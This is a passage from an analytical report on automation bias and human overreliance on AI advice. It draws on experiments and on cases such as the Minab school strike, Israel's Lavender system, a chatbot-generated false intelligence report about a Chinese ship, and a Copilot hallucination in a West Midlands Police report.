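Along with the overall gain, participants got better at telling real problems from false ones, and their response criterion did not change reliably. They understood the short alerts nearly as often as the full ones (95.3% against 97.9%) and clicked the right number about half a second sooner. Much of the benefit probably came from the assistant's choice of problems, since it still had time to announce most of those that arose late in a scene, while the other assistant announced none. Das and colleagues changed the selection, timing and wording together, so the experiment doesn't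 show how much each contributed.

The test had real time constraints, although everyone had the same amount of time. Because every alert was true, it cannot show whether brevity increases overreliance. Participants acted on almost three in ten alerts before the voice had finished speaking. Acting that early is efficient when the alert is right, but it may leave little chance to compare a wrong alert with the number on the screen.

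Adapting the alerts also required knowing exactly what the briefing had contained. In a headquarters, software would have to estimate what an operator had read and remembered, and a wrong estimate would leave her with an alert she couldn't interpret. After each scene, participants with the adapted alerts remembered the problems no more accurately than the others did, which matters if operators have to hand over to the next shift.

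An interface can flag a decision as important without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School, compared the two kinds of help in full games of chess, with about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an "action signal" revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, an "attention signal" marked the same moments as important but didn't recommend a move. Players also played some games without help.

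Both signals improved results. Action signals led to better moves at the time, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. Attention signals helped less at first but also improved later moves. Strong players got more than 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players needed the explicit advice.

Poulidis and colleagues think that being told the answer interrupted the players' own reasoning. The suggested moves may also be part of the explanation. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) points out that a chess engine chooses its move assuming the player will continue perfectly. A person who follows it may reach a position that is excellent for a computer but too difficult for them. Military or medical advice could have the same flaw if it assumes follow-up steps that the user can't carry out.

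The advice in the chess study was highly accurate, so following it was not overreliance. An attention signal could help prevent overreliance because it contains no answer to accept. If the software had only marked the vehicles behind the farm for the analyst to examine, she could not have approved a strike simply by accepting its answer. She could still have made an omission error by ignoring every place it left unmarked.

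Attention signals only help when people have time to check, though. Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals when speed is critical and the signals are reliable, such as when pilots are told to turn to avoid a collision. They base this on argument, and their experiment, as they describe it, did not vary the deadline. An attention signal that arrives with four minutes left gives the analyst time to watch the video, but with ten seconds left she may still have to guess.

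### A second reviewer

Adding a second person does not guarantee fewer errors. In Skitka's second cockpit experiment, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments, but pairs made no fewer errors than students flying alone. Across all crews, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each.

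The pairs shared a screen and saw the same directives, so the aid could mislead both of them at once. The co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do, and each person could assume the other was watching. People tend to make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. A second signature on a strike request can fail in the same way if the second officer reads the first one's approval and the AI's label before looking at anything else.

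An independent reviewer sees the evidence but neither the AI's answer nor the first person's. In the invented example, the analyst received 100 labels and accepted 80, of which 72 were right and 8 were wrong. A colleague then classifies those 80 cases without seeing the labels. If there are only two possible answers and she is right 80% of the time, she will disagree, on average, with 6.4 of the wrong labels and 14.4 of the right ones. That leaves 1.6 wrong labels unquestioned, but someone must resolve about 21 disagreements, most of them false alarms.

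These figures assume that she is as accurate on the cases that fooled the first analyst as on the rest. Often she won't be, because blurred video that is hard for the first analyst to interpret is hard for her too. Hiding the label prevents the AI from misleading her, but it doesn't make the evidence clearer.

If the colleague needs four minutes per case, the independent review takes more than five hours for all 80. The two people can work at the same time, however, so the review may add little delay unless they disagree. The organisation then needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. Striking by default means that a disagreement won't prevent a mistaken strike, while waiting by default will leave some correct labels unused. Skitka's crews were not independent in this sense, so the benefit of blind review for AI advice under a deadline has been calculated but not measured.

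### Holding people accountable for accuracy

Experimenters usually make participants accountable by telling them that they will have to justify their performance afterwards. This adds no step to the decision itself, but is meant to make participants check more carefully from the start.

In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a university thesis, lists this among the findings that accountability improves performance. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had already proposed accountability as a remedy for automation bias in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), after a series of studies with two groups of participants.

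Professional pilots responded differently. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick) reports that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The experimenters' instruction may have added little because pilots already answer for their decisions every working day.

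What people are accountable for probably matters more than how accountable they feel. An official whose manager asks only about the wrong fraud scores she accepted can protect herself by rejecting more scores, including correct ones. If the manager asks only how many files she closed, she can protect herself by accepting the scores. Measuring accuracy would count both wrong scores she accepted and correct scores she rejected, but the manager can do this only by finding out later which scores were correct. Shaw and Nave rewarded accuracy with a bonus and immediate feedback, and this did not reduce the use of correct advice. None of these experiments compared accountable people on a short deadline with accountable people on a long one.

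### Planted test errors

Airports can measure screeners' vigilance during ordinary work through threat image projection. Software inserts a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener decides whether the bag contains a threat. The system then records whether the screener caught the fictional threat and reveals that it was fictional, so that nobody searches the bag for it.

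The method addresses two problems. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could never estimate from them how many a screener would miss. People who almost never find what they are searching for also become more inclined to decide that nothing is there. Fictional threats give screeners something to find, and the immediate feedback shows them what they missed.

An office could plant wrong AI outputs in the same way, revealing each one as soon as the official has decided. If 1% of its fraud scores were wrong and it replaced another 4% with deliberate errors, she would see an error about once in 20 files instead of once in 100. If she updated her expectations from experience, as most of the students who classified ships did, her estimate of the error rate would stay around 5% instead of falling towards zero between real errors.

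The office can also use the planted errors to estimate H, the share of wrong outputs that staff reject. An official who catches 30 of 50 planted errors has a rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%, so a rate based on five or ten errors is too imprecise to be of much use. The office also needs to record how often she rejects correct outputs, since she could get a perfect rate by rejecting everything.

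With 200 files a day, eight would be tests, taking about 4% of her review time. A bigger problem may be that she uses less of the software's correct advice. The planted errors make the software seem wrong five times as often as it is, so she will also be more cautious about some correct outputs. The size of this effect under a deadline is unknown. Airport screeners work while passengers queue, which shows that the procedure can be used under time pressure, but not whether it works as well as it does without that pressure.

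The tests must also resemble the mistakes that the real system makes, since the Berlin students who had learned to watch for missed faults were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. The organisation must be able to remove each test reliably before anyone acts on it. An office can intercept a false fraud score before a letter goes out, but a false rocket launcher planted in a live targeting system could kill people if it wasn't removed in time, so a headquarters should run such tests only in exercises.

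## How wrong outputs reached military decisions

In most experiments, one person sees an AI output and decides what to do with it. In a military headquarters, several people may handle the output before anyone acts, and the officer who approves the action may see only a typed report or a line in a list of targets. After a mistake, investigators have to ask which of these people could have stopped it.

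Individual overreliance means accepting a wrong output despite having the time, evidence and authority to reject it. But a commander may already have decided how many outputs staff must process, how long they can spend on each one or how many errors are acceptable. Staff who then approve a wrong output with little checking are following organisational policy.

One way to separate an individual's overreliance from organisational causes is to imagine a careful colleague in the same job, with the same screen, orders and time. If she would probably have caught the mistake, the individual's reliance on the output was an important cause. If she would also have let it through, the organisation has to change the data, the orders or the time available. Both causes can be present in the same case.

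### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that their account rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon has not commented on it.

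The Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* summarises the first steps. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

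Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft took off and boarding teams got ready. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that a chatbot had generated its contents and got the cargo wrong, and called off the boarding.

Much of the information needed to judge the analyst is missing. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed what the cargo really was or what checks the report went through before it circulated. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced an error, although The Maritime Executive writes that the analyst did not detect it. CNN's sources could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The published summaries do not mention a deadline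 for the analyst or explain why officials took a second look.

The analyst's part looks like individual overreliance, since a careful colleague would probably have compared the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest before sending it. This is uncertain, though, because a manifest may list a pump or an alloy under a name that only a specialist in nuclear exports would recognise, and the check would then have required a second person. Nobody can say whether a deadline contributed without knowing how much time the analyst had.

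The commanders, by contrast, apparently mistook the report for an analyst's judgement, so they did not apply any caution they had about chatbots. The standard format also gave them no visible sign of doubt. Sending the report to more people added no protection unless one of them looked at the manifest.

The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes. If every AI-derived statement had been marked and linked to its source, the first recipient could have asked the question that officials asked only once aircraft were in the air. Delaying the operation to check would have carried little risk, because a cargo ship is slow and easy to follow, whereas an armed boarding could have led to fighting between the United States and China.

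### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based largely on unnamed officials, some directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182.

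The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes to the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main database. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) notes that the school also had its own website.

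The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that the Pentagon's targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, because pictures taken in 2019 should have shown the pitch and the walls. The images may have been older or less sharp than reported, or they may have shown a school that nobody recognised.

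A planner with a paper list could have made the same mistake from the same record. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Pentagon investigators who later spoke to Bloomberg agreed that the data was bad but named other causes as well, including heavy reliance on AI.

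### Old data and a short deadline

The American military had warnings that its data were old, according to a CNN report of July 2026 summarised in Aydogan (2026), *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. The report cites three people familiar with the matter, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts showing which information needed rechecking, and that commanders who wanted to move quickly set the alerts aside.

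Bloomberg's sources described something closer to overreliance. They said some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's Maven software combines more than 150 kinds of data for planning and targeting. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

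Both accounts could be true. The platform with the alerts may have been separate from Maven, or some people may have seen alerts that never reached others. But the accounts involve different errors. Staff who took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound made an omission error, whereas commanders who dismissed a correct alert relied too little on the software. Those commanders seem to have been in a hurry, and nothing suggests that they distrusted the alerts.

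The alerts may also have been of little use. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so a large share of the list probably carried a warning. If most entries had one, an officer could learn from the warnings that the list was old, but not which site had become a school.

The time pressure came from the administration, which wanted an overwhelming first attack. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Analysts updated the records of mobile and more dangerous targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. This order is reasonable if the risk is that a target has moved, but a building's use can also change.

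Yet analysts could have checked the records before the final days, since the Minab record had been wrong for most of a decade. If reviewing one record took 30 minutes, 1,000 records would take 500 hours, or about a week for 13 analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project, blames neglect for such failures. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports his view that targeting declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

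Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them. Such reviews were optional but had become routine. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

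A careful analyst given the main database, a few minutes and no civilian-protection review would quite possibly have approved the site too. The main causes therefore appear to be bad data and orders that set the pace, with misplaced trust in Maven making both more dangerous. The UN mission also held the United States responsible, finding that it had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence".

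### Whether AI nominated the school

More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Bloomberg investigation does not fully answer these questions. It reports that the site went into Maven with other potential targets, still under its old classification, and "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". That wording does not specify whether software or a person recommended the site, but EconoTimes interprets it to mean that Maven did.

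"Nominated by AI" could also mean several things, and the evidence differs for each.

| Possible role of AI | What is known |
|---|---|
| It discovered the site and proposed it as a new target | Unlikely, because the military database already listed the site |
| It moved the site up the list for the first day | Possible. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance, but no published evidence shows how it ranked this one |
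| It processed the site without exposing the old classification | Consistent with the investigators' account, although Palantir denies that this was its job |
| It ordered the strike | No evidence. American officials say that people make these decisions |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* similarly concludes that the available reporting does not establish that AI decided on its own to attack a school. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have relied too heavily on AI, because a human can make that decision by approving a list without reading it.

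An earlier strike shows more clearly how an AI detection can lead to an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but people misjudged it as a threat.

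### The changes to Maven

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises the changes. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Central Command has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

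A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks have already caught some anomalies. The checks could have helped at Minab if they had compared the old classification with recent images or the school's website. But Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases, so an error can remain there after someone has spotted it, and other users of the record may never learn of it.

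Before the strike, some staff assumed that Maven would give warnings it was not built to give. Since the changes, it does give them, which makes the assumption more reasonable and so harder to question. The absence of a warning will now look like proof that a target is safe to hit, even when the evidence against the target is in a source that Maven doesn't search. If CNN's sources are right that commanders dismissed alerts in February, more alerts will make no difference unless someone has the time and authority to act on them. Some defence officials still think a repeat is likely, according to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, another summary of the Bloomberg report.

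The Pentagon's findings could change all of this when they are published. Officials said the investigation was nearly complete, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the report until after the elections. The causes had still not been officially explained on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which draws on an article in The Atlantic.

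### Lavender and approvals in seconds

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system centres on whether commanders knowingly reduced human approval to a formality. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used Lavender to mark people in Gaza for killing. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described software that scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

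According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found the system right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks and any woman on the list had to be a mistake.

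Such a check finds only one kind of error. Suppose ten of 100 names are wrong, and one of those ten is a woman's. Even an attentive officer would reject only that name and approve the other nine wrong ones. The time required was enough to make a fuller check impractical. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each.

Commanders could also increase the number of names by lowering the score at which Lavender marked someone as a militant. This produced more targets, including more people with weak or no links to an armed group. On this account, commanders had chosen how to weigh missing militants against killing the wrong people before an officer had 20 seconds to review a name.

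In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that the target met the conditions in international law and the military's own directives.

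Some of this disagreement is about words, since software that combines many sources into a list of suspects could fit either description. The factual dispute is about how officers treated the names. Officers could spend 20 seconds on each case even when a directive requires an independent examination, so the directive doesn't disprove the officers' account. But six anonymous sources can't show how common the practice was, and outsiders would need the case files to settle the dispute.

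Later reporting put more emphasis on how many civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (New York Times, December 2024) found that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said it had followed the law.

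That limit applies to the people near a target and is separate from Lavender's reported 10% error rate in identifying targets. An army can accept both, in which case a strike on a wrongly identified man may also kill his family and neighbours.

If the six officers are right, individual overreliance explains little of the harm, because commanders knew roughly how often the system was wrong and chose to use it with almost no checking. Training on automation bias would not have given the approving officers more evidence or time. If the military has described its rules accurately, the 20-second approvals broke them, and the officers who gave them and their supervisors would be to blame.

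### Air-defence crews who trusted or overruled their systems

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British military's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

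The crew could have held fire, so this was overreliance. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But another crew with the same training would probably have fired too. The classification rules covered missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have, and the battery was operating without its full communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. Ten days later, Patriot missiles brought down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

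People can also trust that a system is working when it isn't. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet returning from a mission over Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a data link for sharing aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and that the ship's systems had tagged the jet as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew wrongly believed that the link and the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft were working. With the link down, the missing "friendly" tag was much weaker evidence that the jet was an enemy than it seemed.

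The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The American military's investigation supports a slightly narrower claim about the ship's Aegis combat system than Kahn and colleagues make. Aegis recorded a steadily climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, but the crew had to interpret the data themselves, and they reported a descending fighter.

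Stress and expectation explain much of this. The investigators thought crew members had unconsciously fitted the readings to the attack they expected. The captain also had only a few minutes to decide in the middle of a gun battle, so time pressure contributed here too, although the data were correct. Teaching this crew to be more sceptical of computers could have made them even less likely to believe the altitude readings.

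The ship's large screens showed where the aircraft was but not its altitude. To tell whether it was climbing or descending, crew members had to compare successive readings from a small panel, which made mistakes easy. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

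## How officials act on automated advice

Unlike air-defence crews, public officials rarely have to decide within seconds, but many have more cases than they can examine properly. In experiments, they follow automated advice selectively, and seem readier to follow it when it fits what they already believe. This can protect people from some wrong outputs, but it can also expose them to errors that match an official's beliefs.

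### Stereotypes and second opinions

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three Dutch experiments on how people follow advice, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence of automation bias.

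That comparison shows whether people defer to algorithms more than to experts, but not whether they defer too much to both. If 40% of participants had followed a wrong prediction whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, the experiment would have found no difference, even though 40% had over-relied.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice.

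Selective adherence could make human review unfair even when the algorithm treats everyone alike. Suppose an algorithm wrongly gives low scores to 100 people from the majority and 100 from a minority. If officials reject 60 of the majority's wrong scores and 40 of the minority's, the remaining errors affect 40 people from the majority and 60 from the minority. Human review has halved the number of errors but introduced a bias against the minority.

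The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms.

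This is plausible, but the experiment did not test civil servants before the scandal. Civil servants may always have behaved differently from the earlier participants, or they may have answered more carefully because they recognised what the survey was about. Even if the scandal changed their behaviour, the experiment does not show how long the change lasted or whether it persisted under a heavy workload.

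### Police officers who agree with the software

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that police officers also judged advice by whether it matched their own view. In the experiment, 124 Dutch officers received recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. These either agreed or disagreed with the officers' intuitive professional judgement, and came with or without an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their judgement. They kept to their own judgement when the recommendation differed, according to *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (ALGOPOL, 2023), a summary from the project behind the research. Explanations made no difference.

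Officers who tend to keep their own answer when the system disagrees will reject many wrong recommendations, but they will also gain little from right ones. Suppose an officer is right in 70 of 100 cases with two possible answers, and the system is right in 80. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 38 cases, of which the system will be right in 24 and the officer in 14. If the officer always keeps her own answer, she will still be right in 70 cases, and the system will affect only her confidence.

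Some extra confidence is justified when she and the system agree, since they will be right in 56 of those 62 cases, or about 90%. If the system learned from records that officers like her created, it may share their mistakes, and the figure would then be lower. If the system is less accurate than she is, keeping her own answer is the better policy. An officer can't choose sensibly between her own answer and the system's without knowing how often each is right.

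*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of predictive policing advice on retired police officers and members of the public. The combined explanations raised the retired officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions, and none of the three kinds helped people trust the system appropriately.

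These experiments all concern what people believe about advice and its source. They did not vary time pressure or make participants answer to a supervisor for disagreeing with the advice, although both pressures affected clerks in Poland.

### Overrides in Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a publication on the information society and human rights, the software used demographic information and answers from an interview that a clerk conducted at a computer. It gave each entry between 0 and 8 points and used the points to calculate the profile.

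HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, points out that the interview questions sounded open-ended but had a fixed set of answers. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The system put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the Ministry of Labour intended the profile as advice, which clerks could accept or refuse. But it also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions. These aims conflict, because every refusal makes decisions less uniform. In early statistics, clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 profiles. AlgorithmWatch attributes this mostly to a lack of time, but clerks also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

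It is tempting to conclude that clerks were approving profiles without thinking. The override rate can't show this by itself, because it depends on how often the profiles were wrong as well as on what the clerks did:

override rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

As before, p is the share of outputs that are wrong, H is the share of wrong outputs that staff reject, and F is the share of right outputs that they reject. If clerks never rejected a right profile, F would be 0 and H would be the override rate divided by p. This is the highest possible value of H for a given override rate, because any overrides of right profiles would leave fewer overrides of wrong ones.

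| Share of profiles that are wrong | Most errors that a 1% override rate could catch |
|---|---|
| 1% | All of them |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% |

The override rate alone doesn't show how well clerks catch errors. A clerk who overrides 1% of profiles may be catching every error if 1% are wrong, but if 20% are wrong, she misses at least 19 of every 20 errors. At either error rate, clerks who rejected a tenth of profiles at random would catch only about a tenth of the errors, and most of their overrides would replace a right profile with a wrong one.

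The true value of p for the Polish system is hard to establish because the software could apply the ministry's points formula correctly and still deny someone the training she needed. An independent counsellor could interview a random sample of applicants without seeing their profiles, but her judgement would also be open to dispute.

The count may also have missed disagreements. Clerks entered the answers, so a clerk who thought a profile was wrong could have changed an ambiguous answer instead of refusing the result. She would then be counted as accepting the software's advice. A clerk who knows which answers lead to which profile can also use the software to justify a decision she has already made.

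Despite these doubts, AlgorithmWatch's explanation is worrying. If a clerk accepts a profile she thinks is wrong because she fears her supervisor, she needs protection when she disagrees, and more training would not give her that. But a requirement to justify disagreement does not always suppress it. Screeners at the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline overruled about a third of their tool's "mandatory" labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

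### Caseload as time pressure

A caseload limits the average time officials can spend on a decision, but they can still spend longer on some cases. A clerk who has to see 20 applicants in a 480-minute day has an average of 24 minutes for each. She can give one difficult case 50 minutes by taking less than a minute and a half from each of the other 19. If she does this for five cases, the other 15 applicants each lose nearly nine minutes.

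This flexibility makes a caseload easier to manage than a countdown, provided the clerk can tell which cases need extra time. If an applicant protests that his profile makes no sense, she has a reason to look again. But if wrong profiles look like right ones, she has no good way to choose, and spending more time on one applicant may leave less for another whose profile is also wrong.

Overriding the software can add to the backlog. If each override takes 15 minutes of writing and discussion, a clerk who overrides two profiles a day spends two and a half hours a week on overrides, in which she could have seen six more applicants. Her manager can see the resulting queue, but it doesn't include people who received the wrong profile and went home without help, so the clerk's output looks better when she accepts errors than when she corrects them.

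Pressure from a backlog also builds up over time, unlike pressure from a short deadline. If 100 new applicants arrive each week and a clerk can see 94, 60 people are waiting after ten weeks. She may feel more rushed in the tenth week than in the first, even though the files are no harder. No single decision will look hurried to an investigator who reviews it later.

The Polish evidence does not measure how much caseload contributed to the low override rate. Randomly assigning some clerks a smaller caseload, and checking a sample of both groups' decisions blind, would separate the effect of time from that of case difficulty.

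### The football match that never happened

In October 2025 West Midlands Police included an AI-generated error in a report defending the exclusion of visiting football fans. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the police had reliable intelligence of high local tension and calls for some residents to "arm themselves". The city's safety advisory group, which includes the council, the police and other bodies, had to recommend safety conditions for the match.

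The police's view of the visiting fans was based largely on violence in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. On 1 October a West Midlands officer discussed the violence with Dutch police in a video call. The officer made handwritten notes, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes. The chief inspector of constabulary could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said, according to the inspector's letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

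The safety group first met on 7 October. Two days later, its chair asked the police to explain more clearly why they preferred to have no away fans. The gold commander, the officer in overall charge of the operation, replied the next day. The Home Affairs Committee found that his letter contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi fans no tickets.

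After public criticism, the chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for another meeting on 24 October. The silver commander, who ran the planning below the gold commander, prepared the report. It listed Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom as one against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. A police interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

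The invented match can't have caused the original advice, because it first appeared in a report written after the group had given that advice. It may have helped keep the ban in place, since the chair had described the second look as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" and planned to rely on the report. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), says the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban. Given Cooke's dates, that description fits the decision to maintain the ban better than the first decision.

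The AI-derived claims in the gold commander's letter are potentially more serious, because the safety group received them six days before it advised the ban. Cooke found that the police's spoken briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but thought the commanders would have had them in mind when choosing what to recommend. Nobody can say whether the group would have decided differently without the inaccurate claims. The risk of disorder was real, and the police had other reasons for their advice.

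### Who checked the police report

The deadline does not explain the false match well. The gold commander answered the chair's first request in a day, but the silver commander had about a week for the written report. Checking one fixture against West Ham's published results would have taken a minute or two. Neither Cooke nor the Committee reports how long the person who used Copilot had to search, so that person may have been more rushed than the commanders.

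Time pressure had a clearer effect on consultation. The safety group brought its October meeting forward to the 16th at Aston Villa's request, and the police had already recommended the ban by the time they consulted representatives of the local Jewish community. Cooke also blames delays in arranging the community meetings and rejects the police's explanation that they had held back out of respect for Jewish holidays. Earlier consultation with people who saw the visiting fans differently might have prompted the police to recheck their evidence.

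The most senior level of the force approved the report, but some of its information had not gone through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing it. Cooke concluded that the force had therefore failed to validate all the material it used. The safety group asked for more evidence, but in the Committee's view it did not challenge what it received, even though official accounts of the Amsterdam violence were public.

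Those accounts contradicted several other claims in the report. It said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group, and West Midlands Police had already reviewed the Dutch reports that confirmed this. The report also said 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders said the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the report's figure a "professional assumption".

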